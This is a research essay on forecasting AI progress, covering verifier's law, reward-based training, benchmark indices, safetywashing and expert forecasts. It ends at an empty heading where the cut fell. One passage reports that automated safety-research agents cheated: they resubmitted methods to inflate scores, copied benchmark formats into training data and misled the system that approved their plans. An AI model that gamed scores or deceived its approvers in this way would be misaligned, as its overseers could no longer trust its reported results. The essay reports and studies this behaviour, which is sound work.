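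However, if we say popularity was a good predictor that was merely early, the claim is hard to prove wrong, because a topic as broad as transfer learning was bound to produce something impressive eventually. The success of 2018 could also be credited to other popular topics. In a well-known analogy, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake that was mostly unsupervised learning. As Ruder noted, the analogy left out transfer learning. Pre-training on unlabelled text fits LeCun's description at least as well as Ng's. Someone who followed either of them would have picked a problem that soon advanced, but neither man's prediction was specific to language models or included a date.

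## Whether solutions can be checked automatically

Pre-training gave language models broad knowledge without anyone having to check their answers. Since 2024, the leading AI companies have put much more effort into a later training stage, in which a model practises on problems and a program marks its answers. This works best where the program can mark answers quickly and reliably. Whether a program could tell good solutions to a problem from bad ones is a fairly good guide to how well AI systems do on that problem, but there is less evidence that it predicts how fast they improve.

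### Learning from verifiable rewards

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. A common version has four steps:

1. The model writes several different answers to the same problem.
2. A program scores each answer, for example 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

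If two of eight answers are correct, the average score is 0.25, so each correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 83% chance of getting at least one correct answer in eight, compared with 8% for a model that solves it 1% of the time. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve occasionally. Early Atari systems failed at Montezuma's Revenge for the same reason.

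When solutions can be checked automatically, nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, so human skill doesn't set an upper limit on the model's performance. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) makes this point and describes reinforcement learning after pre-training as the dominant approach in the most advanced models.

A checker also helps after training. If an AI system solves a task in 10% of attempts, 20 independent attempts give it an 88% chance of at least one success. The system needs a reliable checker to identify which attempt to submit, and with one it can stop as soon as an attempt succeeds.

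### Verifier's law

The idea that measurement speeds up progress is older than training models on automatic scores. Once researchers agree on a metric, they can compare approaches directly, notice small improvements and build on them. ImageNet helped image recognition in this way. Human grading is less useful for this because it is slow, expensive and inconsistent. Training needs a score for every attempt, whereas researchers may need only one per experiment, so training depends much more on cheap checking.

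The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, applied the idea to training. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily solutions can be verified, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions:

- **Objective answer:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
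- **Fast checking:** checking a solution takes seconds.
- **Checking at scale:** a computer can check many solutions at once.
- **Low noise:** the score closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- **Graded rewards:** the score can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

People can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. Reading someone else's code for mistakes is tedious, but a good set of tests can check any number of programs. Google's AlphaEvolve works on problems that meet all five conditions, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. It repeatedly proposes and tests solutions to a single problem.

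Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he says it's hard for a benchmark to become popular if it fails the first four conditions. His sample therefore contains almost no hard-to-check problems, so it can't show whether AI solves those more slowly.

The word "solvable" also makes the law hard to refute. Anyone can check the prime factors of a large number by multiplying them, but nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to find them. A computer could check every proof in Epoch AI's test on 68 Erdős conjectures, yet the first run solved only two. Easy checking removes one obstacle to progress, but a problem may still be very hard to solve.

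### Five problems compared

The ratings in this table are rough judgements. The last column follows METR's comparison of domains.

| Problem | Objective answer | Fast | At scale | Low noise | Graded | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | By averaging over problems | Fast |
| Coding | Mostly | Usually | Yes | Depends on the tests | Share of tests passed | Fast |
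| Computer use | Usually | Slower | Yes, on virtual machines | Often poor | Sometimes | Fast, from a low level |
| Self-driving | For crashes | No | With a fleet or simulator | Poor | Distance between failures | Slow |
| Essay writing | No | No, for human graders | Only with model graders | Poor | Yes, but people disagree | No comparable measure |

Competition mathematics comes closest to meeting all five conditions. Its main weakness is that a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning and still get full marks.

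In coding, tests can show that a program works but miss other faults. METR (2025) gave AI agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that the projects couldn't use without changes, because of poor formatting, missing tests or low general quality. If training rewards only working code, fixing these faults doesn't increase the reward.

For computer use, someone has to write a check for each task, such as whether the right file now exists, or have a model judge a record of what the agent did. A model judge may be too lenient. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that two earlier judges wrongly accepted at least 45% and 22% of failed attempts. Computer use nevertheless improved about as fast as mathematics and coding in METR's data, which we would not expect from verifier's law.

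Self-driving fits the law better. Everyone can see a crash, and the distance between failures gives a graded score. But the better the car, the longer it takes to measure. If a driver has to take over every 100 minutes on average, observing 100 takeovers takes about 167 hours of driving. A car that is ten times better needs about 1,667 hours. A large fleet can collect these hours quickly, but mistakes on real roads are dangerous, and the score is noisy because cautious drivers take over when they don't need to. Simulators are faster and safer, but they are useful only to the extent that they resemble real traffic.

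Self-driving's slow progress could also have other causes, such as the general difficulty of physical tasks, and four measured rates are too few to separate them. The comparison also can't test the law on essays, because a trend can't be measured without a trusted score that is easy to obtain. METR acknowledges the same gap in its own evidence. Benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. METR doesn't know whether AI is only worse at real tasks or is also improving on them more slowly.

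### Tests across tasks

A better test would compare easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks within one field. Kwa and colleagues did something similar when they rated software tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", meaning features that make a task more like ordinary work than a test. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, though they improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy ones. But even the messy tasks had automatic scoring, and most were far tidier than writing a good research paper.

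In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that AI time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's task suite. He had expected them to be four times longer. On typical internal tasks at AI companies, he thinks horizons are a third to a half as long as on METR's suite.

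Greenblatt based these estimates partly on his own trials. On two very large software projects, agents did what he judged to be three to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research task, they made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress. He thinks agents benefit most from being able to check their own work as they go, because they can write tests, find their mistakes and keep fixing them. He believes the gap is larger between tasks an agent can check itself and tasks only its developers can check than between tasks only developers can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

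He also believes that agents' taste and judgement are improving substantially more slowly than their general abilities. But these are one expert's impressions. Software tasks that are easy to check are often also easy to divide into small pieces, which could explain part of the 20-fold gap.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares more kinds of task, using language models to check their own answers or those of other models. Checking was relatively easy for mathematics problems, Sudoku and a type of logic puzzle, and using a checker to select answers raised scores more on these tasks than on others. Checking a factual answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it, so a model that doesn't know a country's capital can't reliably recognise it either. The paper links this to an earlier finding that models could improve themselves on Sudoku but not on factual recall. These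 results support Wei's idea fairly directly, although the tasks also differ in ways other than how easy they are to check.

If training with automatic checks speeds up progress, AI should have improved faster after companies adopted this training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train these models largely on problems with checkable answers. But to show that checking caused the acceleration, researchers would need similar measurements over time for skills that are hard to check.

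Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink made a forecast that later data could test. They had a language model rate 17,951 tasks from US occupations on eight features that matter for reinforcement learning, including how easily a program can verify the result, simulate the task and give frequent feedback. Tasks that need a physical body, about 44% of them, scored zero. Compared with earlier indices of AI exposure, power plant operators scored higher, while musicians and chief executives scored lower.

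The eight ratings tend to rise and fall together, and a single underlying factor explains 69% of their variation. So even if high-scoring tasks progress faster, it will be hard to tell how much of this is due to verification.

An experiment that changes only the quality of the checker would avoid this problem. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes an attempt to measure how much self-improving agents lose when an imperfect checker chooses which version to keep. With only 20 test tasks, each version's success rate was uncertain by about plus or minus 24 percentage points. Confirming the apparent trend would have taken about 220 tasks.

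### Bad checkers and model graders

Some solutions take longer to check than to produce. As Wei points out, anyone can propose a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. Checking all the facts in an essay can take longer than writing it. A single example can prove that a program has a security flaw, but proving that it has none means ruling out every possible attack.

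An inaccurate checker can also be worse than a slow one, because training favours whatever the checker accepts. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, and the checker accepts all 10 but also accepts 45% of the failures. About 50 attempts then earn a reward, and 80% of those are failures, so the model mostly learns to pass the check without solving the problem. If the checker accepts only 1% of the failures, more than 90% of the rewarded attempts are real successes.

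Researchers are trying to build better checkers for tasks that no simple program can mark. One approach is to write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do, and have a language model grade the answer on each item. A medical answer might get points for naming the likely cause, mentioning a dangerous alternative and saying when to see a doctor. The total serves as a reward that allows partial credit, but the model can still misjudge an item or miss a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

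Model graders can be good enough to be useful. The new judge in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other, and it almost never accepted a failed attempt. Most of the improvement came from its design, since giving the older judges the same language model helped only modestly. An AI agent designing such a judge reached 70% of the quality of the expert-designed one in 5% of the time, but struggled to find the design choices that mattered most.

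Other groups are automating the writing of checkers. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that changes an existing computer task's request, starting conditions and checker together. It then tests the checker on outcomes whose correct verdict is already known. *Veritas* (2026) presents a system that writes checkers for tasks that lack them, as most tasks from real-world use do. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, its checkers mostly erred by rejecting correct solutions, while the official checkers more often accepted wrong ones. Veritas's developers haven't yet tested whether better checkers make models improve faster.

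Language models have become persuasive although no program can tell whether an argument will change someone's mind. This seems to contradict verifier's law, but researchers can still measure persuasion, though slowly and noisily, by asking people for their opinions before and after they read an argument. Models also see a great deal of persuasive writing in pre-training, so they can learn the skill without a checker. The lack of an automatic checker therefore doesn't mean that a skill will stagnate.

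### Automated research on measured safety failures

Some AI safety problems have good benchmarks, and others have none. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how far AI agents could get on ten problems that have benchmarks. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with a harmful request).

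For each failure, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. It then used what it and the other agents had learned to propose another method. The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

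closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model starts at 60% and reaches 90%, the method has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this percentage across the benchmarks. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so agents couldn't succeed by ignoring one benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

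The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Optimising several different imperfect scores together therefore worked fairly well, but when agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the best of so many inflates the result by chance. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20% on average, but Anthropic puts the agents' lead over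 the best human idea at only 20%. The study shows that agents can search through many methods when the methods are easy to score, but it isn't a fair comparison of agents and people.

A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format into the training data or misled the system that approved their plans. None of the methods the study reported as its best came from these attempts. Chen and colleagues warn that agents that pursue high scores more strongly could do more damage.

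Other projects have had similar success where results can be scored. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks. Anthropic also reports that its agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This task is a stand-in for the future problem of supervising AI systems more capable than people. Researchers can score the stand-in because they know the right answers, but they won't know them for the real problem.

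### Ranking research areas by ease of automation

In January 2026, Jan Wehner tried to predict which of ten research areas AI would first speed up ten-fold. His forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates each area from 1 to 10 on seven criteria, with a higher number meaning easier to automate. The criteria and their weights are:

- feedback quality (2.5)
- dependence on labour rather than computing power (2.5)
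- routine engineering rather than new insight (1.5)
- short tasks (1.0)
- commercial incentive (0.5)
- low risk that AI systems sabotage the work (0.4)
- available data (0.2)

| Research area | Type | Feedback quality | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | Capabilities | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| Training and inference efficiency | Capabilities | 9.1 | 7.1 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | 6.0 | 6.2 |
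| Post-training | Capabilities | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| AI control (limiting harm from untrusted AI) | Safety | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | Safety | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Pre-training algorithms | Capabilities | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising very capable AI) | Safety | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 4.0 |

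In Wehner's forecast, capabilities research averages 6.4 and safety research 5.2. Feedback quality accounts for nearly all of this difference. If both groups had the same average feedback score, the gap would shrink from 1.24 points to 0.06, because the other six criteria almost cancel out. Because the ranking depends on Wehner's belief that feedback matters a great deal, it isn't evidence for that belief. He spent about a week on the forecast, combined his own ratings with those of three AI models, and asks readers to take the conclusions lightly.

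One reader objected that feedback on capabilities research will get slower. Once AI systems can do most week-long tasks, testing an improvement on harder tasks may take even longer, while parts of safety research could still use short tasks. A quick test that predicts results on long tasks could avoid the delay, but it might be noisier.

*Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* (2026) gives a second, rougher ranking based only on feedback quality and economic incentive. It puts scalable oversight first and interpretability second among the safety fields, while Wehner's scores put interpretability third and scalable oversight fourth of five. Both rankings place theoretical work at or near the bottom. The differences in the other positions suggest that forecasters can't yet reliably judge how easy it is to check solutions across a whole research area, perhaps because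 each area contains some problems with solutions that are easy to check and others with solutions that are hard to check.

Several kinds of safety problem lack a usable score:

- **New failures:** nobody has built a benchmark for them yet.
- **Rare failures:** if a model misbehaves once in 100,000 conversations, a test needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it even once.
- **Slow failures:** some may appear only when an agent has worked for days, so each experiment takes at least that long.
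- **Hidden knowledge:** researchers want to find out what a model knows but doesn't report, and often have no independent way to confirm the answer.
- **Theory:** an argument about how future AI systems will behave may be wrong in ways that no present experiment reveals.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research on such problems could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers might then wrongly believe a model is safe, even if the research agents had not tried to deceive anyone. A forecaster who counted papers or claimed solutions would see fast progress on these problems whether or not it was real.

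## Progress inherited from general models

A research problem can now progress without anyone working on it. Companies train one general model for thousands of uses, and what it learns in pre-training helps with many of them, so scores on many benchmarks rise together. Researchers can estimate how much a problem gains this way by comparing models' scores on it with their general ability. But the estimate can be too high, because companies may also have trained their models specifically for that problem.

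### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and can compare models that took different tests, much as examiners compare students who sat different exams. The formula for a model's expected score, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

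Scores on two benchmarks can rise at very different speeds as the same models improve. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from examples, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4. But ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, 11 points above GPT-5, from August 2025, or about 13 points a year. At that pace, going from 20% to 80% would take about a year on ARC-AGI and a little over two and a half years on WeirdML.

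*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier version of the method on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. The ability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

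### How much the common factor explains

Psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe how people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the same idea to AI, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

The usual method is principal component analysis. Researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then find the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models. This sum is the common factor. If 12 benchmarks were unrelated, it would capture only about 8% of the variance in a large sample.

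In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that a single common factor explained 78% of the variance in scores on 12 benchmarks among 27 base models, which have had only pre-training, and 71% among 26 chat models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the common factor explains about half of the variance. The share may be lower because Epoch AI used a wider variety of benchmarks, all created since 2023, including tests of vision and of long tasks on a computer. Epoch AI also filled in many missing scores with estimates.

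In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) needed three factors to explain about 97% of the variance in performance among 77 open models. The largest was general ability, and the other two mostly reflected reasoning and programming. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a study that found three factors with another that found only one.

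Forecasting depends more on whether the common factor predicts results researchers haven't seen yet. Ruan and his colleagues used the scores of weaker models to predict stronger models' performance on complex tasks outside the original benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that these predictions were more accurate than those based on model size or computing power.

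Comparing models from different years makes benchmarks look more closely related than they are. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. But some of the data run from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and the newer model would outscore the older one on almost any test. Even two skills that companies train separately will correlate strongly if both improve every year.

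### Inherited and problem-specific progress

To split a problem's progress into two parts, a forecaster can regress its scores on the index:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a + b · C + e

Here s is a model's score, so the left side is the logarithm of its odds of success, and C is its ECI. The slope b is how much these log-odds rise when general ability rises by one point, and this gain is the inherited progress. The residual e is how much better or worse the model does than its general ability predicts, and a rise in e over time is problem-specific progress.

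Epoch AI has fitted such a curve to ARC-AGI, with b = 0.21. The table applies it to three OpenAI models, using their scores on the benchmark's first version, as listed by LLM Stats, a website that compiles benchmark results.

| Model | ECI | Expected score | Actual score | Actual odds divided by expected odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 154.7 | 88% | 90.5% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 156.2 | 91% | 93.7% | 1.5 |
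| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 158.6 | 94% | 95.0% | 1.2 |

In the four months from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5, the odds of success on these puzzles doubled, from 9.5 successes per failure to 19. The index rose by 3.9 points, which predicts a 2.3-fold increase in the odds. General improvement is enough to explain the whole gain, so the results show no sign of progress specific to these puzzles.

The result is approximate. An error of one point in either model's index would change the predicted increase by more than 20%, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 156.4 to 165.9. The calculation is also slightly circular, because the index includes ARC-AGI, as Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* shows. Recalculating the index without ARC-AGI would avoid this.

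The slope can also include the effect of deliberate work, which is a bigger problem. If every company trains its models on similar puzzles while also improving their general ability, the regression will count the gains from that training as inherited. Comparing models with the same general ability helps, because models from a company that has worked more on a problem should have higher residuals.

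Epoch AI publishes a version of this comparison for whole fields. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates a model's ability using only the benchmarks from one field, such as mathematics. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* notes that these scores can't show which field is improving faster in the long run, because the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace. The mathematics scores can reveal a sudden jump, but they would not show if every company's models improved faster at mathematics than at other things year after year.

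### Thousands of tasks rated by workers

Benchmarks cover few of the tasks people do at work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested AI more broadly by asking experienced workers to grade its answers to tasks from their own occupations.

The study started with a US government list of job tasks and kept those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then turned each task into specific examples of about 150 words that contained all the necessary information. Workers confirmed that an example was realistic, estimated how long the task would take a person, and graded answers from five models on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. They did not know that AI had written the answers. The results cover 6,648 tasks, 41 models released between June 2023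 and August 2025, and about 61,000 grades.

On average, 60% of answers met this standard. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to more than 70% in summer 2025. It rose at a similar pace, 8 to 10 percentage points a year, on tasks that take from five minutes to 24 hours. This finding partly depends on a formula that assumes the odds of success shift equally at every task length, but Mertens and colleagues found no significant difference between lengths when they let the shift vary. Gains were also broadly similar across most groups of occupations.

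They call this pattern a "rising tide". In a "crashing wave", models would go quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length. When workers graded the results, tasks ten times as long had 24% lower odds of success. The same team's reanalysis of METR's software tasks found 66% lower odds.

Because task length affects success so little here, the time horizon is a misleading measure of progress. It doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's estimates for software, although success rates rose only gradually. Doubling the task length lowers the odds of success by just 8%, so an 8% improvement in the odds is enough to double the horizon. In the reanalysis of METR's software tasks, doubling the horizon takes an improvement of about 38%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

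We would expect broad, even gains if most progress comes from general models. But the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from companies training models on work tasks, and its design may have made long tasks look too easy. Many long jobs are hard because someone has to find the right files, use software or talk to colleagues, and the examples left this out. Models also had to answer in 700 words or fewer, even when the task would take a person several days. And if some of the grades are close to random, success will seem to depend less on task length than it really does. Mertens and colleagues calculated that errors in the workers' time estimates would have to be implausibly large, typically a factor of 5.5, to explain the difference from METR's results.

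### Safety benchmarks that improve by themselves

Ren and colleagues asked which safety benchmarks measure something other than general ability. If a benchmark score correlates closely with general ability, a company can train a larger model and present its higher score as a safety advance, which the researchers call "safetywashing". The correlation also suggests to forecasters that the score will rise without any safety research.

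Ren and colleagues gave each chat model a general ability score from the common factor of the 12 ability benchmarks. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' ability scores and their safety scores, where higher always means safer. They count any correlation below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
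|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in a conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
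| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and the pursuit of power in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

As models became more capable, they got better at recognising what is ethical, but their behaviour did not improve in the same way, and they became more sycophantic. The distinction between knowledge and behaviour does not reliably predict what will improve with capability, and Ren and colleagues advise measuring the correlation between capability and benchmark scores instead of guessing it. Small differences in a benchmark's design can reverse the correlation. On BBQ, a test of social bias, it is 0.77 for questions that contain enough information to answer and −0.37 for questions that don't.

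The correlation with accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score of a model's answers had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, because getting more questions right improves the score even if the model's confidence is no more reliable. A measure of calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy, had a correlation of only 0.20.

Progress can be slow even when the correlation is high. The correlation shows that better models rank higher but not by how much, so a forecaster also needs the slope. These results describe models from mid-2024 or earlier, and the correlations may have changed since. The automated researchers in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study reduced sycophancy in small models by training against it. If companies do the same with their best models, the negative correlation for sycophancy could disappear.

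### Attention when progress is inherited

Attention to a problem affects only the problem-specific part of its progress. Suppose general ability rises by 13 index points a year. Nobody works on problem A, but its slope is 0.21, so its log-odds rise by 2.7 a year. Problem B has a slope of only 0.05, so it inherits a rise of 0.65 a year, and a large research community adds another 1.0. If both start at 10%, A reaches 63% after a year and B reaches 37%.

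Counting the people who work on problem A would miss nearly all the effort behind its progress, because that effort went into general models. This may matter less for older evidence. For example, the Atari systems in Brundage's 2017 forecasts were built for games and couldn't improve speech recognition.

The link with general ability is also easier to measure in advance than difficulty or timeliness. Researchers can run a few dozen existing models on a new benchmark before anyone has tried to improve the scores. But if all the models score close to zero, the scores vary too little to estimate how steeply they rise with general ability. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

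### When general ability isn't enough

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 90.4% on the second, but only 30.2% on the third, according to *Claude Opus 5* (2026) by ARC Prize, which runs the tests. The third version requires a model to explore unfamiliar environments, so doing well on the static puzzles was not enough. The Decoder gives the previous record as 7.8%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and puts Anthropic's Fable models at around 20%. Such large differences between leading models of the same summer suggest that something other than general ability mattered. Scores on the third version were low but rose quickly, with one release nearly quadrupling the previous record.

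A system built for one problem can also outperform the general model it uses. ARC Prize reports that in 2025 the company Poetiq scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2 with a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6%, so the system presumably added at least 16 points to Gemini 3 Pro's own score. It cost $30 a task, compared with $2.20 for the best commercial model.

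Anthropic's models show the effect of a company's priorities. After removing general ability from its benchmark data, Epoch AI found a weaker pattern that separates models good at long computer tasks from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named the pattern "Claudiness" because the five models furthest toward the computer-task end were all Claude models. The pattern is only borderline significant, but later results agree with it. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have consistently done better on software than their general ECI predicts. They have done worse on mathematics, although the gap was less than one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

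Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, so improving it improves every skill. In a "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, and scores rise together because companies can afford to work on all of them at once. The benchmark data would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, and sees stronger evidence in how much companies spend on specialised training data, such as reinforcement learning tasks for particular industries. Companies would have less reason to buy this data if general training were enough.

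A test on an unusual skill that no company had trained for could help decide between the two, but outsiders don't know what the training data contain. The answer matters most for problems with little commercial value. These would keep improving along with everything else in a deep world, but in a contingent world they would improve only if someone paid for the training. Without that training, a slope estimated from years when companies were training for everything would predict too much progress.

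## How well experts, panels and models have ranked AI problems

Forecasters have to weigh effort, prerequisites, difficulty and checkability. AI researchers and professional forecasters have published such forecasts since 2016, and they have been poor at predicting which tasks AI would master first. Most also expected AI to improve at language and mathematics much more slowly than it did.

### Four benchmarks, forecast in 2021

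In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach by June of each year from 2022 to 2025. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt compared the first year's forecasts with the results. The last column of the table expresses this comparison as odds of success.

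| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Actual odds divided by forecast odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Contest mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | 7.0 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% | 1.6 |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Recognising images that an attacker has slightly altered | 70.4% | 66.6% | 0.8 |

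The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Low pay may have played a part, since the average prize was about $80 per benchmark. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, around $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score. The score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

Hypermind's forecasters predicted that AI systems' mathematics score would rise from 6.9% in 2021 to about 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt found this surprisingly optimistic, but AI systems almost reached that score three years early.

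The size of the error also depended on when the language model Minerva was released. Minerva raised the record on MATH from about 7% to 50.3%, and it came out on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. If it had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. When a score jumps like this, a one-year forecast can be badly wrong even if the forecaster has the longer trend roughly right.

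A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that past benchmarks could have served as a warning. The best score on LAMBADA, a language test, had risen from 7.3% in the paper that introduced it to 49% within a year. When researchers have tried only a few systems on a new test, a low score is weak evidence of how soon someone will do much better.

Language models set the records on both MATH and MMLU, so the two big surprises probably had a common cause. The same advances did little to improve results on the robustness benchmark, the only one of the four where progress fell short of the forecast. That shortfall fits the slow progress on adversarial inputs since 2013, although one benchmark over one year would be weak evidence by itself.

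### What the better forecasters knew

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and this time he did well. The best MATH score rose to 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th.

In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had expected MMLU scores to rise because general language models would improve, and GPT-4 set the record without training aimed at the test. For MATH, he had listed possible sources of improvement and estimated how much each would add. Most of them contributed, but he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. His method amounts to forecasting progress inherited from general models separately from progress specific to the problem.

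Steinhardt ranked himself and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, joint first among the forecasters he could compare. AI experts in a 2022 tournament came next, then the tournament's "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting all kinds of events), and finally Hypermind. The ranking covers only two benchmarks. The tournament had asked about 2024, so Steinhardt had to judge its participants against Metaculus's newer forecasts instead of results.

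Knowing about one recent result may have mattered more than general forecasting skill. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% by 2024. Minerva reached 50.3% around the time they answered. Steinhardt notes that the AI experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva's result.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament

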